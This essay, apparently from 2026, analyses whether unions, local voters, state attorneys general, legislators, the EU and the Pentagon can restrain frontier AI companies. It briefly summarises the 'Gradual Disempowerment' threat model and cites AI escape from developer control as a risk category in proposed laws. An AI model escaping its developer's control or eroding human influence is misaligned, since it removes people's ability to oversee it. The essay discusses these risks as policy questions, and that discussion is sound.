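Some unions want the AI companies to grow. *Why Isn't American Labor Leading the Fight Against AI?* (Mills Rodrigo, 2026) reports that spending on data center construction reached a record $6.5 billion in July 2026 and accounted for all of that month's growth in nonresidential construction. North America's Building Trades Unions, a federation of 14 construction unions, announced a training partnership with OpenAI in March and a labor agreement in April for building Oracle and OpenAI's Stargate data center campus in Michigan. The electricians' and plumbers' unions have since joined OpenAI and the investment firm Blackstone in an alliance against moratoriums on data centers (Bomey, 2026, *Why unions are split over AI as data centers take off*).

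Electricians have good reason to support data centers, because construction pays well by the hour but the work is irregular. In Northern Virginia, data centers have given members of Local 26 of the electrical workers' union many more hours and allowed the local to take on hundreds of apprentices. Its political coordinator, Don Slaiman, made a different argument in public, saying that people who want to keep streaming movies and talking to chatbots should support the buildings these services depend on. Tyler Turner, president of the office workers' union OPEIU, replied that labor should unite against data centers because of the technology they make possible. OPEIU's members work in offices, where AI is most likely to compete with them.

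Galbraith expected unions and employers to become allies when demand is strong, and the building trades partly fit this prediction. AI companies want data centers built quickly, and the unions share in the spending. In Galbraith's account, the allies passed their higher costs on to later buyers. This alliance may also harm other workers, including other unions' members, if the finished data centers run software that replaces them. Demand is also strong in only one part of the construction market. Excluding data centers, private nonresidential construction spending was nearly 8 percent lower in June 2026 than a year earlier. The trades therefore depend on AI companies for work, so opposing those companies is risky.

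Electricians probably have more leverage over frontier AI companies than any other union members, since a data center cannot open without them. So far they have used that leverage to win work and training, and have given the companies political support in return. The unions with the strongest reasons to restrain AI have less leverage because the companies that build it need much less from them.

The American Federation of Teachers fits Galbraith's prediction less well, because its members neither work for AI companies nor build for them. It has partnered with Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic to train teachers to use AI. Its president, Randi Weingarten, does not support a national moratorium on data centers, though she appeared at the event where Senator Bernie Sanders unveiled a bill for one. Arthur Wheaton, a labor specialist at Cornell, told Bomey that many unions will support a technology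 if it comes with training and does not replace jobs. That may explain the union's position better than strong demand does.

### Workers inside the companies

Employees of AI companies are more like the steelworkers, because they work for the firms in question. For years they hardly needed unions because, as the organiser JS Tan explains in Blanc's *How Can Tech Workers Defeat the Oligarchy?* (2026), they were in such demand that anyone unhappy could leave for another job. Companies kept them with perks and discretion, and often by living up to their progressive values.

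Tech workers organised late, and mostly over specific grievances. Google employees walked out in 2018 over the company's handling of sexual misconduct claims, and members of the Alphabet Workers Union rallied against layoffs in 2023. The New Republic's *Who Should Own the Robots?* dates the first certified union at a major American tech company to 2022, at the game maker Activision Blizzard. KQED's *Tech Workers Have Long Resisted Unions* names AI and the immigration agency ICE as newer reasons to organise.

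Tech worker organising has had modest results. Jacobin's *Reckoning With the Failures of Tech Worker Organizing* (2026) examines why the movement struggled to turn its victories into lasting power. In *How to Seize the Means of Tech Production*, Lansing (2026) reports early-stage union drives at several large San Francisco companies, but the organisers will not name the companies for fear of being fired. Lansing also counts Alphabet's workers as unionised, which is generous because the Alphabet Workers Union has mostly campaigned without the right to negotiate a contract.

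The most effective action by staff at a frontier AI company did not involve a union. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to move to Microsoft, which had offered them jobs, and Altman was back within days. The job offers gave the staff strong bargaining power, but they used it to defeat the board, which was responsible for supervising Altman.

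AI may now be reducing the scarcity that made such threats work. Anthropic said in an October 2026 securities filing that Claude wrote over 90 percent of the company's code contributions in September. Jacobin's *Tech Workers’ Leverage Over Employers Is Shifting* (2026) blames AI above all for the workers' loss of power. But Tan dates the change to 2022, before AI could write much usable code. Interest rates rose that year, and companies began laying people off, including AI ethics teams, partly to regain control over restive staff.

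The 90 percent figure also makes engineers seem more dispensable than they are. Someone still has to decide what to build and check the result, and one engineer quoted in The New Republic described the job as "more like an AI manager now". Frontier AI companies also have few employees relative to their value. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI are worth between $140 million and $167 million per employee, according to Jacobin's *The Bosses’ Oldest Dream* (2026), so losing even a few leading researchers could be very expensive. Those researchers probably still have considerable power, but many own shares in the company, which gives them a reason not to slow it down.

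### Does AI end labor's leverage?

Suppose a strike that stops all output costs a firm $100 a day and costs the strikers $40 a day in lost pay. Over 20 days, the firm would lose $2,000 and the strikers $800. A raise worth $1,000 would then be worth striking for, and the firm would lose less by granting it than by sitting out the strike. Now suppose AI improves the firm's outside option by keeping 70 percent of output going. The firm would lose only $30 a day, or $600 in total, so it would refuse any raise worth more than $600. The strikers would still lose $800, which is more than they could hope to win.

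*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) extends this argument from firms to whole societies. It argues that economies and governments have served people reasonably well partly because they needed people to work, pay taxes and fight. As AI takes over these roles, they have less reason to look after people's interests. This can happen without anyone planning it, as each firm or government adopts AI because it works better or costs less. People's losses of economic and political influence can also reinforce each other, since companies that need fewer workers can use their wealth to influence governments that rely less on taxes from wages.

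The evidence on whether AI is reducing young people's employment is mixed. Jacobin reports that a Stanford study of payroll data found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the fields most exposed to AI fell 16 percent in just over a year. Noah Smith's figures show no such fall among young adults as a whole. Both can be right if young people are finding work in less exposed fields. Even so, a shortage of entry-level jobs would hurt unions, and The New Republic argues that AI is eliminating roles before the people in them start to see themselves as workers with common interests.

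Forecasts are much gloomier. In the most extreme of three scenarios that Anthropic published in 2026, nearly one in five knowledge workers is out of a job by 2030, and labor's share of national income falls from 60 to 45 percent. But employment is a poor measure of workers' leverage. The firm in the example could keep its entire staff and still refuse them a raise, because their leverage depends on how well the firm could manage without them for 20 days.

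Bottlenecks are the best reason to doubt that workers' leverage will disappear. The example assumes that the 70 percent of output that AI maintains during a strike is useful by itself. If three of the firm's ten workers do something that every product needs and AI cannot do, a walkout by those three costs the firm the full $100 a day. Each of them then accounts for about $33 of the daily loss, up from $10 when it took all ten to stop production. The other seven have no leverage unless the three strike on their behalf, and the building trades' support for data centers suggests that the seven could not count on that help.

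A contract can also create a bottleneck. McClatchy's contract bars AI from doing union members' work without their direct control. The actors' contract bars studios from using an actor's digital replica during a strike if the use requires the actor's consent and the actor could refuse to work. That keeps the cost of a strike closer to $100, though the ban does not mention synthetic performers. Unions can win such clauses most easily while a strike still hurts employers, which is a reason to seek them soon.

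Legal rights can protect workers even when a strike would not. Politico's journalists successfully challenged two AI products through arbitration, without striking. German workers have stronger legal rights, and Equitable Growth's *Boosting U.S. worker power and voice in the AI-enabled workplace* presents Deutsche Telekom as a case of collective bargaining that steers AI towards complementing workers' skills.

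Votes do not depend on having a job. Retired people cannot strike, yet politicians are wary of cutting their pensions. Kulveit and colleagues would answer that governments have respected voters partly because they needed voters' taxes and cooperation, so votes could lose their force too. That is a serious long-term worry, but a weak reason to dismiss votes while most adults still work. American unions are already turning to politics on issues that bargaining cannot settle. The AFL-CIO, the main union federation, is pressing state legislatures to restrict AI surveillance of workers. The Teamsters want to require a human safety operator in driverless taxis and trucks, which brings them into direct conflict with Waymo, a sister company of Google.

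## Can civil society or states check them?

A frontier AI company needs land, electricity, legal permission and large customers as well as workers. Towns and governments each control some of these, so they can pressure a company that unions cannot influence.

### Blocking data centers

In a March 2026 Gallup survey, 71 percent of American adults opposed building an AI data center in their area, 48 percent of them strongly (Fortune, 2026). Only 53 percent opposed a local nuclear plant. Few of the opponents knowingly live near a data center, since only 8 percent of Americans are sure there is one near their home, according to a later Fortune (2026) article. The University of Virginia's *Data Center Opinion Project*, which found 65 percent opposed, argues that the industry never expected to need public support in the way it needs land and water, and that this support is now becoming scarce.

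Voters acted on these views on November 3, 2026. *Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026) counts 41 local ballot measures on data centers, and voters sided against the centers in 40 of them. They approved 27 restrictions or statements of opposition, including five complete bans, twelve partial bans and three six-month moratoriums, and rejected 13 measures that would have helped or endorsed data centers. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters turned down a proposed review requirement. The count slightly overstates the opposition, because such questions tend to reach the ballot where opponents have already organised. Nine of the 40 results were non-binding, and 21 came from Ohio. *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) credits Black environmental groups with years of campaigning before the election.

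Opponents blocked or delayed data center projects worth $98 billion in the second quarter of 2025, according to Data Center Watch, a tracker run by the security firm 10a Labs. Most of that total came from delayed projects. Dozens of jurisdictions have passed moratoriums, according to HotHardware.

It is much less clear that local opposition to data centers changes how companies build AI. Campaigns in Tucson and Memphis affected the facilities but not the models. Tucson's council voted unanimously in August 2025 against annexing the site of Project Blue, a large data center that would have used city water. The developer switched to air cooling and pursued the project outside the city limits. In Memphis, residents and the NAACP fought the gas turbines that powered a data center belonging to Elon Musk's xAI. The county gave xAI a permit for 15 turbines, and the company installed more across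 the state line in Mississippi.

Local opposition has little effect on a company until it is very widespread, because the company can build in another town. If a company needs five sites and twenty would do, the first fifteen refusals would at most force it to accept slightly worse sites. The sixteenth would leave it a site short. Even a national moratorium like the one Bernie Sanders has proposed would leave sites abroad. Delay is a more serious threat, since AI developers stay at the leading edge for only months. But slower construction does not make a company test its models more carefully, and none of the measures Bonatesta lists requires more careful testing. Grove City, Ohio, for example, now requires a public vote on developments that use more than 50 acres, 20 megawatts or 500,000 gallons of water a day.

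Companies have responded mainly with money. In early 2026, Microsoft promised to pay the full cost of powering its data centers and to stop asking for local property tax breaks, and Anthropic promised to cover any electricity price increases its data centers caused. These promises address the complaint about bills, which is probably the cheapest one to settle.

Congress then took a similar approach. President Trump signed the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act on December 3, 2026, and it makes data centers pay for their own grid connections, according to ABC News' *How bipartisan permitting bill could reshape the energy landscape, including data centers* (2026). The law also makes federal approvals harder to contest. MPR News' *House passes bill to speed up permitting reviews* (2026) reports that it tightens deadlines for environmental reviews, exempts projects with limited federal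 involvement, and generally gives opponents 150 days to challenge an approval. Industry groups and the AFL-CIO supported the law, consistent with the building trades' support for data centers. Several large environmental groups and the NAACP opposed it, as did tribal groups, according to CBS News' *What to know about the bipartisan permitting reform law*. Because the law concerns federal permits, it mostly doesn't affect November's local bans, which rest on control over land. It does more to weaken campaigners who relied on federal environmental lawsuits.

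### The fight over OpenAI's structure

A campaign over OpenAI's legal form dealt more directly with the company's conduct. OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit and later added a for-profit arm, which the nonprofit controlled and which capped investors' returns. In December 2024 the company proposed to end the nonprofit's control. State attorneys general supervise charities, so OpenAI needed California and Delaware not to object. Dozens of California nonprofits, foundations and labor groups formed a coalition, EyesOnOpenAI, to press California's attorney general to protect the charity's assets. Former employees and legal scholars wrote to both states.

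The attorneys general had unusual leverage because OpenAI was under pressure to restructure by the end of 2025. If it missed that deadline, an investment of up to $40 billion led by SoftBank could have shrunk to $20 billion. In May 2025 OpenAI dropped its plan to end the nonprofit's control, saying it had listened to civic leaders and the two attorneys general.

OpenAI's October 2025 restructuring was a compromise. The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, appoints the for-profit company's directors, and its safety committee can halt the release of a model. But the restructuring removed the cap on returns and gave the foundation about 26 percent of the company, slightly less than Microsoft received. Nearly the same people sat on both boards, so the foundation's control depends on directors restraining a business they also run. OpenAI had meanwhile subpoenaed several of its critics, including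 the advocacy group Encode, saying it wanted to know whether Musk, who was suing the company, had funded them. The critics called this intimidation.

This campaign won more influence over a frontier AI company's governance than any data center vote has, but it would be hard to repeat because it relied on OpenAI's origins as a charity. Google and Meta have no nonprofit parent for an attorney general to protect.

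### State laws and the attempt to override them

California can also regulate the companies directly. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It applies to models whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations, and its heaviest duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, which are those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion in damage, and report serious safety incidents to the state, usually within 15 days. The law also protects employees who report safety concerns.

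California's SB 53 does not let the state block a model. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2 percent of annual revenue for any company with the full set of duties. The legislature passed a stronger bill, SB 1047, in 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it after OpenAI, Google and Meta objected. Anthropic endorsed SB 53, while OpenAI asked California to treat companies that had signed certain federal or European agreements as already compliant.

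Even these modest duties would disappear if Congress preempted them. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, and that December Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge such laws in court. Since then supporters of preemption have offered federal rules in exchange. A draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan would have overridden state laws for three years, as Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported. It would also have required audits of the leading developers twice a year. Although Trahan is a Democrat, House Democrats came out against the draft within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). The two sponsors introduced a revised version, the FRONTIER Act, in July 2026. A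 Senate draft from September combines preemption with a duty of care for AI companies, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026).

AI companies and their investors have spent heavily on the fight over state AI laws. Leading the Future, a political action committee that favours a single national framework, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. Its backers included the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Its first target was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored his state's frontier AI law, the RAISE Act. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group on the other side, which opposes overriding state laws unless Congress adopts stronger safeguards. This disagreement among the companies gives legislators some room to act, although both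 sides now influence who gets elected.

### Anthropic's draft bill

Anthropic's proposed AI safety bill disappointed many people who had expected the company to favour strong rules. On October 16, 2026, Politico published the confidential draft, which Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. It would let the government block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of harm above the California thresholds, through a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, explains that only the Commerce Department could suspend a model, and that it would have to persuade a federal court. Outside evaluators, whom the developers could pay, would check the models and report any imminent risk within 72 hours.

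*Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) compares this unfavourably with the FRONTIER Act. Evaluators under Anthropic's draft would not need a license, so Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI expects them to compete by offering cheap and undemanding audits. The court would have to consider how a blocking order would harm the developer and its users, but the draft does not mention the harm from leaving a dangerous model available. Commerce could never set standards for evaluators or for safe models. Since the draft also overrides the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois, only Congress could strengthen the rules later. Hashim considers the draft better than FRONTIER on company security and on AI that automates AI research.

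Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, replied that the draft put into legal language ideas Anthropic had advocated for months, and left out some of what the company wanted. He said the preemption wording was "not precise enough" and that Anthropic would revise it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, thought this reply dealt with details and missed the central problem. In November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, had already objected to the first essay in that series, arguing that the company leading the race should not decide how the industry is policed.

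Hashim thinks the draft is the work of a company trying to protect itself from a government that has already targeted it. That is a good reason to want a judge involved before officials can block a model, but it doesn't explain why evaluators should need no license.

### Europe and the Paris Call

The European Union has gone further than any American state. Since August 2025, its AI Act has required developers of the most capable general models to assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and secure their models. In August 2026, the European Commission gained the power to enforce these duties. It can fine a developer up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and can order a model off the European market. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the voluntary code that explains how to comply, but Meta refused.

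Europe has been softer on the businesses that use AI. In May 2026 its negotiators agreed to postpone the rules for high-risk uses, which include hiring and managing workers, from August 2026 to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI inside regulated products. The delay therefore helps employers that deploy AI more than it helps frontier AI companies. Europe's threat to force a model off its market is strong because the market is large, but carrying it out would also hurt European businesses, which would lose a tool that their foreign competitors keep.

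Agreements among countries are weaker. Six countries and ten companies, including France, Canada, OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on November 9, 2026. The signers promised outside testing "where appropriate" and shared warnings about serious incidents, but the agreement sets no deadlines or common risk limits, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). A company that breaks these promises risks little more than embarrassment. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

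### When the state is the customer

Governments also buy AI, and the dispute behind Hashim's remark began with a purchase. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. Early in 2026 it demanded the right to use Anthropic's model Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic insisted on exceptions for mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk and to use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct private industry.

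Anthropic did not give way, and on February 27 Trump told federal agencies to stop using its products and Hegseth announced that he would apply the label. Within hours OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon. Sam Altman later admitted that the timing looked "opportunistic and sloppy", and OpenAI added explicit language against domestic surveillance. Anthropic sued, and in March a federal judge in San Francisco temporarily blocked the government's measures, finding that they were probably illegal retaliation for the company's public stance. In April an appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a related designation while it considered the case.

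The contract itself gave the Pentagon little leverage. Anthropic's annual revenue rate was then about $14 billion, so even the full $200 million in a single year would have been about 1.4 percent of revenue. The label was much more dangerous because it could make Anthropic's other customers choose between Claude and their own defense contracts, whereas a private buyer can withdraw only its own business. The government could punish Anthropic and turn to a rival, but it could not make the company agree, at least in the short run.

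The Pentagon argued that an elected government should decide how its armed forces use a lawful technology, and said it did not want to do either of the two things Anthropic had ruled out. The first point is serious because voters can remove a president but not Amodei. But the government was trying to remove a limit on what it could do to its own citizens, and it used a threat rather than asking Congress for a law. That served the government's freedom of action more clearly than it served the public.

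### Is the state strong enough, or too close?

The case for relying on states is that only a national government can ban a model across its whole territory and punish a company that ignores the ban. A town can refuse a site and a charity regulator can delay a restructuring, but a company can usually find another site or another legal form. A national government can also demand information that the company would never give a customer or a union.

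The opposing argument is that states want these companies to succeed. They use AI in their armed forces, hope it will bring growth, and fear that restraint will help their rivals. MPR News reported that House Speaker Mike Johnson defended the permitting law partly by citing competition with China. Galbraith came to a similar view in *The New Industrial State*. A state may also restrain a company and keep the power for itself, as the Pentagon tried to do. Both arguments can be true, because a government strong enough to check an AI company can also use the company against its citizens.

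The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, concludes that the pressure has to come from outside government. Its 2025 report *Artificial Power* argues that AI companies have gained power over work, public services and infrastructure whether or not their products perform as promised. The institute wants campaigners to connect AI to problems people already have, such as high electricity bills and insecure jobs, and to build organised opposition around them. The data center votes suggest this strategy can work very quickly. They also show its main weakness, which is that a movement about electricity bills may lose some supporters once the companies agree to pay those bills.

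Antimonopoly scholars would change the market itself. In *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*, the law professors Tejas Narechania and Ganesh Sitaraman point to concentration at several stages of the industry, from chips and cloud computing to the models. They propose tools that governments have long used on railroads and utilities. One would separate businesses at different stages, so that a cloud provider could not favour its own models. Amazon and Google, for instance, each own part of Anthropic and sell it computing power while developing models that compete with it. Other tools are a duty to serve all customers on equal terms and publicly owned computing that researchers could use instead.

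Separation would make it harder for a few companies to control every stage, and smaller companies would have less money for elections. It might do less for safety. Amodei warns that commercial incentives can cause a "race to the bottom", in a passage Karpf quotes with approval, and more competitors could make the race worse. Competition also strengthens the government as a buyer. The Pentagon could drop Anthropic over its limits on surveillance and weapons because OpenAI was ready to replace it.
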